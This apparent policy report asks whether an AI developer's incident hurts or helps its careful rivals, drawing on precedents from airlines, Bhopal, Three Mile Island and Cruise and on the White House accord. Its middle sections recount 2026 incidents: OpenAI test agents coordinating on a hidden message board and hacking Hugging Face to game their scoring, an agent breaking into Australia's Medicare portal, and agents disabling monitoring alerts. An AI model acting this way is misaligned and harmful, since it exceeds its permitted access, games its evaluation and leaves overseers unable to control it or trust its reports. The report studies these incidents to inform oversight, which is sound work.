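Airline crashes are among the most heavily reported accidents, but passengers have largely ignored them when choosing whether to fly and with which airline. In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) compared demand after accidents with the demand expected without them. They found little or no effect before the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, and only weak signs of one afterwards. Shares in the airline that crashed fell significantly, but the average loss was about $4.5 million, which was small compared with the accident's full cost to society.

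These figures are for the airline that crashed, so they don't directly show what its rivals gained or lost. But if a crash had made many people afraid of flying, that airline would have lost passengers too. The small response suggests that few people became afraid of flying and few switched to other airlines.

Airlines lose few passengers after an accident, so they face little market pressure to be careful. Insurance covers most of an accident's direct costs, which would leave the loss of passengers as the main punishment for carelessness. The economist Ian Savage points out that safety is arguably the most important quality of air travel, but airlines rarely compete on it openly. If AI customers reacted to accidents in the same way, a careless developer's reputation would do little harm to a careful one, but customers would put almost no pressure on the careless developer to improve.

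An aircraft's manufacturer suffers more when the design is in doubt. Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, estimated that a manufacturer lost $21.3 million on average after a fatal crash that raised questions about the aircraft's structure. Regulation and lawsuits did not account for all of the loss, which suggests that airlines reconsider buying an aircraft that may be faulty. Airlines are experts who buy few products at very high prices, so they have much more reason than passengers to find out what went wrong.

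### Would an AI developer's rivals lose or gain?

Innocent firms lost most where buyers could not tell them from the firm at fault, where the flaw seemed to be in the technology they shared, and where new rules applied to everyone. They were more likely to gain where there were few competitors and the problem was clearly limited to one firm. The accidents differ in so many other ways that this pattern is only a rough guide.

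AI customers can tell developers apart more easily than a foreign importer could tell one Chinese dairy from another. The leading developers are few and well known, and anyone can compare their models' answers, though not the precautions each developer takes. But AI often reaches people inside another company's product, so a user may know the product's name but not who developed the model it runs on, just as parents knew Thomas toy trains but not RC2, the company that sold them.

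Whether a fault looks common to the technology depends on the accident. A break-in to one developer's network using a stolen password reveals little about the others. But a model that pursues aims its developer never intended casts doubt on other developers' models too, because developers train their models in similar ways. Lead paint became a problem for the whole toy industry because toy makers shared a practice, and frontier developers have much more in common than one practice.

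New rules after a serious accident would probably cover every developer of powerful systems, as the bills introduced after the Hugging Face break-in would. AI resembles nuclear power in this respect, but AI customers can change supplier far more easily than electricity customers could in 1979. Careful developers might therefore gain business while taking on new obligations.

If the research on bankruptcies applies, rivals are also more likely to gain from one developer's failure because there are few leading developers. After an ordinary failure, such as a long outage or a leak of customers' data, the customers who left would probably go to a competitor. But if an accident frightened the public about AI itself, lost trust and new rules could easily outweigh those gains. Anthropic and OpenAI would then be more exposed than Google or Meta, which have other large businesses to rely on.

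The harm to other companies could also depend on their nationality. Foreign buyers in the milk scandal judged exporters partly by their country of origin. An accident at one Chinese AI developer might therefore hurt DeepSeek and Alibaba abroad more than it hurt American companies, even if the two groups used much the same methods. An accident at an American company could likewise hurt other American companies more than Chinese ones.

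### Did openness protect careful firms?

A developer deciding whether to accept assessors would want to know whether openness reduces the damage from someone else's accident. The most relevant evidence comes from the Bhopal leak. Blacconiere and Patten looked at what chemical firms had written about the environment in their financial reports before the leak, and found that firms that had disclosed more lost less.

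This doesn't prove that disclosure itself protected them. Firms that wrote more about the environment may have been better prepared for stricter rules, and investors may have known this from other sources. Larger companies might also have written longer reports and found new rules easier to afford. If only preparation mattered, a poorly prepared firm would have gained nothing by describing its condition in detail.

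A later study, *Environmental Information and Market Reactions to Environmental Legislation*, dealt with part of this problem. It examined how chemical firms' shares reacted in 1986 to an American law on cleaning up polluted sites, and used government data to estimate how much each firm might have to pay. Firms with more to pay lost more, and the study found "some evidence" that firms with more extensive disclosures in their annual reports lost less. This weakly supports the Bhopal result, but the study concerns a new law rather than an accident.

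The kind of disclosure also seems to matter. *Differences in Social‐Cost Disclosures* studied cotton textile firms that faced a costly new environmental standard. Their shares fell, but they fell less if the firms had already published figures for what the standard might cost them. Other kinds of information were associated with larger falls. An AI developer that publishes how often its safeguards failed in testing may therefore reassure investors more than one that describes its commitment to safety, though a high failure rate could alarm them instead.

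All three studies measured how investors reacted, mostly to the prospect of regulation. Investors have money at stake and can pay analysts to read long reports. The evidence on buyers, from the milk scandal, is discouraging. Government inspectors cleared some exporters of contamination, but Bai and colleagues found that these firms did no better than firms nobody had inspected.

The inspectors had examined few exporters, so the estimate is imprecise and could have missed a moderate benefit. Foreign buyers may also not have known which firms had passed, since their newspapers reported little of the detail. Or they may have known but distrusted the inspectors, whose government had just presided over the scandal. If buyers never heard the results, AI developers need to publicise their assessments better, but if buyers distrusted the inspectors, developers need assessors with stronger reputations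 than their own.

Timing could be another reason for the difference between chemicals and milk. The chemical firms made their disclosures before Bhopal, so buyers and investors could not see them as a response to the disaster. The dairies' inspections came after the scandal began, when buyers had good reason to see them as an attempt to rescue exports. No study has compared the two directly, but a developer that waits for a rival's accident before inviting assessors would be taking a considerable risk.

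*Industry reputation crisis and firm certification* found that Chinese dairy firms sought more and more certificates after the scandal to stand out from competitors. It argues that the spread of certificates may have made each one less credible. Competition from imports, which consumers trusted more, made this worse. Independent tests of AI could lose credibility in the same way if every developer advertises some kind of test after an accident.

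## What have AI incidents done to other developers so far?

AI incidents have so far harmed the developer at fault more than its rivals. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, California sued OpenAI and no other developer. Rivals have mainly faced proposals for new rules, some of which predate the break-in. Rivals have also had their own incidents, so it is hard to tell how much of any trust they lost was due to OpenAI's failure. The known incidents come mostly from developers that accept a lot of outside assessment, partly because these developers are more likely to find and report them.

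### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack, with some usual safeguards switched off. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, where they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

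A flaw in the test made the task impossible for many of these agents, so they looked for ways to cheat. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, although Hugging Face believed they were after the answers. Some joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task. METR had a few weeks to study about 1,300 very long transcripts and left much of the reading to AI agents that it said were often unreliable. Its conclusion about motive is therefore less certain than its count of the agents.

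The intrusion lasted about two and a half days, but the known damage was modest. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents reached five customer datasets and that Hugging Face found no other effect on its customers' models or applications. The agents also entered systems used by a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and an account at another service.

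OpenAI had an earlier chance to stop the agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a 27 June alert about suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board. The on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue.

### What it cost OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and sued OpenAI's foundation and its operating company on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names no other developer. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, while assuring the public that it had them under control. No court has ruled on these allegations yet.

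Bonta wants the court to order changes to how OpenAI works, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two defendants would owe $400,000 together, which is trivial for OpenAI. Other ways of counting could produce a much larger sum. But an order to slow down or redesign its testing would probably hurt OpenAI more than the penalties.

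Part of the case rests on OpenAI's safety promises, so that part would be hard to extend to a competitor that had promised less. The other part is a claim that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, which could apply to any developer. If that claim succeeds, other states could use it against Anthropic or Google.

According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI responded that the state had singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI has an obvious interest in sharing the blame, but its rivals' records partly support this claim. Boone also reports that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm ChatGPT allegedly did to children and other users. Those cases are unrelated to the break-in, so they shouldn't be counted among its effects.

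There is less evidence of commercial damage. Hugging Face's chief executive praised OpenAI's collaboration on the day OpenAI disclosed the incident (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). In late September, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu). A company in commercial trouble could hardly seek such a valuation. But this is weak evidence about individual contracts, because a hospital or bank that decides against buying a model has no reason to announce it.

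### Rivals with incidents of their own

Tech.co's *AI Models Are Breaking Free* describes how OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own test records. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that its own models had hacked three outside companies unnoticed (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

More cases soon followed. On 4 August, UK AISI reported 19 actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). By late September, the Wall Street Journal had reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

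This makes it very hard to measure the spillover from OpenAI's failure. A customer who left Anthropic in August could have been reacting to the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic's own incidents, or a general impression that AI agents were out of control. A reader who learned of OpenAI's incident and suspected Anthropic of something similar would have been right. News coverage also grouped the two companies together, as in Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026).

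OpenAI's incident clearly affected Anthropic in one way, by prompting it to look for incidents it had missed. The search caused Anthropic some embarrassment, but the companies its models had hacked were better off knowing about the hacks. A study that counted only lost sales and falling share prices would capture Anthropic's embarrassment but not the benefit to those companies.

### What share prices can show

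The largest reported fall in AI shares came on Monday 14 September, almost two months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) links the fall to chief executives' calls for slower development. The break-in was only one of the reasons for those calls.

Chipmakers' shares fell the most. Nvidia fell 3.3%, Advanced Micro Devices 4%, and Micron and Sandisk about 5%, while the Nasdaq lost 0.5%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). If Nvidia's shares usually move 1.5 times as much as the market, the market's fall would explain about 0.75 percentage points of Nvidia's drop, leaving an abnormal return of roughly -2.5%.

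Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet, which owns Google, rose the same day. Roytburg (2026) explains in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* that investors were separating companies that depend on endless spending on AI from those that could profit by cutting it. If investors had lost faith in AI itself, they would probably have sold Meta and Alphabet too. The day's trading is better evidence about expected spending on chips than about trust in AI developers.

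An event study of the break-in itself would have to start from 21 July, but OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies most dependent on selling AI, had no publicly traded shares at the time. Alphabet and Meta did, but most of their value comes from other businesses. If AI models account for 5% of a company's value and an incident at a rival cuts the value of that part by a tenth, the company's shares would fall by 0.5%, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary daily movements.

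Private valuations don't supply the missing evidence. Anthropic's leaked prospectus pointed to a valuation above $2 trillion in September, but its revenue was growing and its models were improving, so nobody can say what the company would have been worth without the summer's incidents.

### Which proposals for new rules came first?

The dates suggest that the Hugging Face break-in was only partly responsible for the push for common rules, although many proposals appeared around the same time.

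| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | The US government makes Anthropic suspend its Fable model over cybersecurity concerns |
| Before 1 July | AI companies offer G7 leaders a common framework for setting standards |
| 14 July | Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposes a US-led standards body |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the break-in |
| 23 July | Two bills on powerful AI systems reach Congress |
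| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three incidents of its own |
| Mid-September | Amodei and others call for slower development |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord |

In September, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test models before release. Rubio-Licht reports, citing CNN, that these talks began before that month's alarm and came from Hassabis's July essay. The essay appeared a week before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026), Hassabis had by then held talks with the White House, European officials and competing companies.

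Hassabis proposed that developers share new models with the body 30 days before launch, and that the body could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks (Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026)). Two days later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared his proposal with Amodei's plan for a federal agency that could block a release and Altman's plan for an international forum that would certify countries and companies. All three had asked for outside checks on frontier models before the incident became public.

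An earlier problem at another developer may have had more to do with it. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* notes that Hassabis's essay followed a temporary American export ban on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Every developer had reason to fear the same treatment, and predictable testing would be better for business than a sudden ban. That would also be a spillover, but from Anthropic to its rivals. The timing alone doesn't prove the connection, though, and the companies' approach to the G7 shows they already had a broader interest in shared standards.

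The break-in's influence is clearer in later events. Sponsors of one of the July bills cited it, and the White House accord followed a long run of reported safety failures. Without the break-in, people would probably still have debated a standards body, but with less urgency and less support for binding rules.

### The Medicare breach in Australia

In Australia, one developer's incident more clearly affected the rules for all developers. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

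OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a search through billions of old agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, at an address it uses for security tips from the public. Staff there first saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

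The agent had accessed aggregate statistics and file names, and OpenAI found no sign that it had seen personal information (Mitchell, 2026, *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct consequences minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Much of the anger was about the delay in notifying the government, which OpenAI could have shortened by about a month by writing as soon as it recorded the breach.

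On 10 November, the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could penalise any AI company that broke mandatory safety and security rules, refused independent checks of its models, or failed to notify the government quickly of a cybersecurity incident. Australia's AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. The government also accepted a recommendation to consider changes to criminal law. One suggestion was to make it an offence for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent its models from doing harm.

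Before the breach, the Australian government was already preparing AI laws for 2027 and had been calling for tighter regulation, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). It had also refused to let OpenAI and Anthropic train models on copyrighted work without a licence. So those companies would have faced new Australian rules even without the breach.

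But the breach probably changed what the rules will contain. OpenAI was slow to notify, which is almost exactly the problem that the duty to report incidents quickly would address, and the criminal law proposals came from a review the government ordered because of the breach. Unlike the sponsors of the American bills, Australian officials had time to learn from the incident, because their plan came about seven weeks after the prime minister announced the breach.

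The Medicare portal breach may harm Anthropic, which had no part in it. Anthropic appeared before the same parliamentary committee at which OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). Its local partner needs government approval for a very large data centre in Queensland, and experts told Reuters that the breach might lead planning authorities to give more weight to whether an AI company benefits the community. If officials delayed Anthropic's project for that reason, that would be a clear spillover, but the need for approval existed before the breach.

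### What happened to Waymo after Uber's and Cruise's accidents?

Self-driving cars offer an older comparison, so there has been more time to see the results. In March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The governor suspended Uber's tests in the state but let Waymo, Google's sister company, continue. Toyota paused its own tests on American public roads. Waymo began charging passengers for rides in the Phoenix area that December. Two years later, Uber sold its self-driving business to a competitor, Aurora.

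The public distinguished between the companies less carefully than the governor did. In late 2017, the American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring organisation, asked American drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle, and 63% said yes. In April 2018, 73% did. The increase can't all be attributed to Uber, because a Tesla driver using that company's driver-assistance system also died in California five days after the Tempe accident. Neither accident involved Waymo, but both probably made its future customers more nervous.

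In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, which General Motors owned. The taxi hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, partly because officials believed the company had withheld information about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

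Waymo kept its permits, and in March 2024 California allowed it to expand into Los Angeles. This time AAA's surveys showed no increase in fear, with 68% of drivers afraid in early 2023 and 66% a year later. By then, many people in San Francisco and Phoenix had seen Waymo's cars, and some had ridden in them. The lack of an increase fits the idea that familiarity limits spillovers, although national surveys taken a year apart could easily miss a short-lived reaction.

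Waymo's experience suggests that a careful company can survive a rival's failure and even gain from it. But California required each self-driving company to have its own permit to carry passengers, so officials could punish Cruise without changing anything for Waymo. AI developers in the United States mostly lack that protection. Without a permit to withdraw, a government may have to choose between suing the company at fault and writing new rules for everyone. American officials have responded in both ways to the Hugging Face break-in.

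A similar opinion survey for the Hugging Face incident would need to ask the same question before 21 July and again within a few weeks, because by mid-September answers would also reflect the chief executives' own warnings. It would also have to ask about companies by name, since a question about AI in general couldn't show whether people had lost trust in OpenAI or in every developer.

### Do incidents come from the least assessed developers?

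The best-known incidents come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the three developers that accept the most outside assessment. This is weak evidence against the claim that poorly assessed developers are the main danger, because an incident becomes public only if someone discovers it, connects it to a developer and reports it. A closed developer can prevent at least two of those steps.

| Incident | How it came to light |
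|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Hugging Face told OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | OpenAI searched its old records |
| Claude models at three outside companies | Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Nineteen actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | UK AISI recorded them |

Only Hugging Face found out without help from the developer or an assessor. Services Australia did not know about the breach of its portal for almost three months, and the victims of Anthropic's agents had noticed nothing. The public would probably still not know if the same things had been done by agents from a developer that never searches its records.

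METR's earlier work has a similar bias. According to The Decoder, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented dozens more incidents. But the report covered only the four companies that had given METR access, so it could hardly have recorded incidents inside xAI or DeepSeek.

OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by mid-October. A month later, according to Xinhua's report on California's complaint, the company had publicly disclosed 27 incidents but had acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators. On those figures, the public knew of about a third of the cases at most, even though OpenAI discloses more than many other developers.

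Counts of published incidents can be misleading. Suppose an imaginary company, Birch, has 100 incidents in a year, catches 80 of them, and publishes 27. Another, Alder, has 200 incidents, but its weaker monitoring catches only 20, and it publishes none. Anyone who ranked the two by published incidents would choose Alder, even though it had twice as many incidents in total. Birch would look even worse if it improved its monitoring and published everything it found.

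A fair comparison would also account for how much each company uses its agents. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and disclosed four serious incidents, or about one per 120 million. OpenAI's search covered "billions" of runs. If that meant two billion and the search found 80 incidents, the rate would be one in 25 million, about five times Anthropic's. With ten billion runs, it would be one in 125 million, almost the same as Anthropic's. The companies may also define a run differently. Anthropic counted unauthorised access to other organisations, while OpenAI's figure covers any loss of control during testing.

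Incident totals can vary enormously depending on what counts as an incident. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. An agent that briefly reaches a forbidden website and one that attacks another company could each count as one incident. AI developers decide for themselves what to count, whereas companies testing self-driving cars in California must report their collisions and the miles they drive, so outsiders can calculate a crude rate.

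The most assessed developers can also be expected to have more incidents because they build some of the strongest models. An agent can't break into a well-protected company unless it is good at hacking. These developers also run many hacking tests, and several of the known incidents happened during those tests. A developer with weaker models might have fewer incidents because its agents can do less, and it could have more as its models catch up, whatever its safety practices.

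Counting incidents against developers could also encourage them to keep fewer records, leaving less evidence about what happened. Bonta's complaint relies partly on OpenAI's own publications, including its report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. The complaint also criticizes OpenAI for publishing too little, so publishing nothing would have been risky too. But a developer that kept few records would have had less to publish and less to hand over.

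METR acknowledged that a harsh report about Hugging Face might discourage developers from inviting investigators after future incidents. It said this concern had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions. The public therefore probably hears about fewer incidents than occur, and those it hears about probably seem somewhat milder than they were.

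## Can an industry bring in its own reluctant members?

An industry can bring in its reluctant members, but mostly when an outsider can punish those that refuse. After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect every plant, backed by a regulator that could shut plants down. The chemical industry's programme after Bhopal had no real penalties at first, and its members cut their pollution more slowly than other firms did. The accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 looks more like the chemical programme. Even so, the signatories that promised to hire an external auditor include SpaceX, whose AI company, xAI, had named no independent evaluator for Grok 4.1.

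### Responsible Care

Canadian chemical companies started Responsible Care in 1985, the year after the Bhopal leak, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1988 as a condition of membership. Each company had to commit to principles and codes of practice, including codes on preventing pollution, avoiding accidents and telling neighbours about hazards. But companies assessed their own progress, the association kept their individual results private, and for the first decade it expelled nobody for falling short.

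King and Lenox (2000) tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. American plants must report their toxic emissions to the government, so the researchers could compare each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business, using figures from 1987 to 1996. Members improved more slowly than non-members. They might have improved even more slowly without the programme, but the result does not support the hope that a shared commitment would be enough.

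Lenox and Nash (2003), in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection*, compared four programmes run by American trade associations to see which firms they attracted. Dirtier chemical firms were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. Heavy polluters have the most to gain from a programme that improves their reputation without making them pollute less. Lenox and Nash did not find this pattern in the forestry industry's programme, whose association had expelled members for not complying. Four programmes are too few to prove that expulsion made the difference, but the explanation is plausible, since a firm that doesn't expect to comply has little reason to join a programme that would expel it.

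Responsible Care seems to have helped the industry's reputation anyway. Barnett and King (2008) found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical firm lowered the value of others, and that this spillover shrank after the programme began. Investors may have believed that the programme was working or that it would prevent stricter laws. Other things also changed in those years, including the emissions reporting itself, so the programme may not explain the whole decline. Still, a company that cared only about its reputation might decide from these results to sign and do very little.

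The programme did better on accidents than on pollution. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that taking part cut a plant's accidents by about two-thirds, after adjusting for differences between firms that joined and firms that didn't. The same two economists found that taking part raised toxic pollution. The most likely reason is that an explosion injures a company's own staff and stops its production, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

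If AI follows the same pattern, a voluntary programme should improve a developer's network security more than its safeguards against strangers misusing a model, because the developer itself suffers when it is careless about network security.

In the 2000s the association began to require independent certification of members' management systems and to publish results for individual companies. The four studies use data from before that change took effect, so they describe Responsible Care at its weakest.

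### Why nuclear operators listened to INPO

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994) describes INPO's inspections. A team of around 20 people, some on loan from other utilities, spent about two weeks at a plant, watching crews work, reading records and interviewing staff. INPO then took its findings to the company's executives and gave the plant an overall grade.

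The chief executives learned each plant's grade at an annual conference, but the public never saw them. An executive with one of the worst plants had to sit among peers whose own companies would suffer if that plant had an accident, and who knew enough about reactors to dismiss excuses.

Embarrassment alone did not always get a company to improve. INPO criticised Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant for years with little result. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent Philadelphia Electric a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives soon left. Rees likens the NRC to a gorilla in the closet, because INPO seldom had to mention it for executives to know it could step in.

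Insurance added a smaller penalty. The utilities' mutual insurer required INPO membership and took the grades into account when it set premiums.

It is hard to say how much safer INPO made the plants. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer in the 1980s and 1990s, but the NRC was tightening its rules at the same time, and since every operator joined INPO, researchers have no non-members for comparison. Both INPO and the NRC also missed corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in March 2002 that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid.

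INPO's reports let executives judge one another, but customers and neighbours learned almost nothing from them. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could keep INPO reports secret if INPO had supplied them voluntarily. Secrecy probably made plant staff more candid, but a similar scheme would do little to help an AI developer reassure the public.

The utilities also had an easier task than the chemical companies. Most were local monopolies, so a utility could show another's engineers around its plant without losing customers. Their reactors were similar enough for visiting engineers to recognize good practice. Chemical companies were more numerous, made very different products and competed for sales. They also had less reason to fear regulators, because no agency could close a chemical plant as readily as the NRC could close a reactor.

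Like the utilities, AI developers are few and use much the same technology. But they compete more fiercely than chemical companies do, and an engineer visiting from a competitor could learn things worth billions of dollars.

### What the six companies promised

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are the corporate signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026. Unlike the others, Nvidia is mainly known for making the chips they train their models on. Mascellino describes the four layers of control that the accord calls for.

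Each company should first monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, both during training and after release. This includes monitoring cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and making sure that models do not break into other systems. An internal team should then check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. Finally, an independent board committee should receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company acts on them.

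This design is quite good on paper, because it lets the auditor report to someone other than the managers under review and calls for repairs as well as findings. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a research and advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht two weeks earlier that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", such as a duty to correct failures. The accord includes a version of that duty, but only the company's own board would enforce it.

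Peer pressure played a large part in the accord. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, relays reports by Semafor and Politico that Mark Zuckerberg had the idea after talking to the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner for China's president. Zuckerberg discussed it with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and sent round a draft before the executives met Donald Trump for lunch. Huang helped persuade the other guests.

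The head of a company with a D+ for safety from the Future of Life Institute persuaded the highest-rated developers, and one with an F, to sign the same document. This was possible because little in it can be enforced. Stan notes that it set no penalties or timetable. Trump called it morally binding, and Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but neither company signed. Both develop their own models and rent computing power to other developers. Microsoft has agreed to let CAISI test its models, so not signing doesn't necessarily mean that it opposes outside assessment. But the two companies have at least as much money and expertise as the signatories. If they can stay out without consequences, a smaller developer will feel little obligation to join.

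### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, known as the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company agreed to do.

| Step | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
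| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is complying | 31 January 2027 |

The companies must also draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of December, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026).

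Deadlines make it easier to catch a company that does nothing, since journalists can report it if xAI has no auditor on 1 January. A company that does the minimum will be much harder to catch. As of 6 December, the pledges were still voluntary and the auditors had no deadline for finishing. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the White House said the companies "will aim" to meet the measures, and that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the new controls are supposed to watch.

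Four weeks is also a short time to hire a good auditor, because specialists are scarce and six large companies are now looking for them at once. Anthropic already has METR, SecureBio and Accenture working inside it, and could presumably name one of them as its auditor. A company with no such arrangements may have to take whoever is available.

The accord does not define a qualified auditor, so a developer in a hurry could use the kind of product that Desai describes, a new offering from the American accountants' professional body and a firm called AIUC. It combines a standard examination of a company's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. This is useful to a business that buys agents, but it would not necessarily reveal what a developer's unreleased models do on its internal systems. Nothing in the accord suggests that such an assessment would fail to meet its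 requirements.

### How the accord compares

| | Responsible Care, first decade | INPO | White House accord, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Each company checks itself | INPO staff and engineers from other utilities | An internal team and an auditor that the company hires |
| Who sees the results | The association, in confidence | Every member's chief executive | The company's own board committee |
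| What a laggard risks | Almost nothing | Shame before its peers, dearer insurance, attention from the regulator | No stated penalty |
| Who takes part | Members of the trade association | Every nuclear operator | Six companies, without Microsoft or Amazon |

The accord's use of external auditors puts it ahead of early Responsible Care. It falls furthest short of INPO in the second row of the table. Zuckerberg and Musk will not learn from the accord how their companies' controls compare with Anthropic's, and neither will anyone else. The signatories could change this with little effort, since they have also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. If each auditor graded the same dozen controls on the same scale, the chief executives could review the grades together without seeing any trade secrets.

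The accord may be backed by something like a threat of government action. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that when the task force began work in October, it told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Companies have reason to take this warning seriously, because the same government made Anthropic suspend a model in June.

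But the NRC's power worked partly because operators knew what would provoke it. Their licences had written conditions, and INPO could help them stay well within them. AI developers can't tell whether a weak audit would provoke the task force, or whether an excellent one would protect them from the next sudden ban. An unpredictable threat encourages companies to stay on good terms with the White House rather than to run their laboratories carefully.

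### A self-regulator without a regulator

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have a more ambitious plan. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Within two weeks, Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relayed a report by The Information that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents. It would also certify outside auditors, which would fill the accord's most obvious gap.

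The companies' model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulator for American brokers. FINRA writes rules for its members, examines them, and can fine or expel them. Federal law requires brokers who deal with the public to belong to it, so expulsion puts a firm out of that business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA and can overturn its decisions.

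The planned AI body would have no government oversight. Stan reports that the companies had originally wanted some, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. The body's enforcement powers are undecided. If membership is voluntary, the most severe penalty it could impose is expulsion, which may matter little to a developer that didn't want to join.

FINRA's history offers a way round this. Its predecessor began under a 1938 law, and for decades brokers did not have to join. But the law let members refuse to give outsiders the discounts that brokers gave one another, so a broker who stayed out paid the same prices as the public. Most found membership worth the trouble. Congress made it compulsory in 1983.

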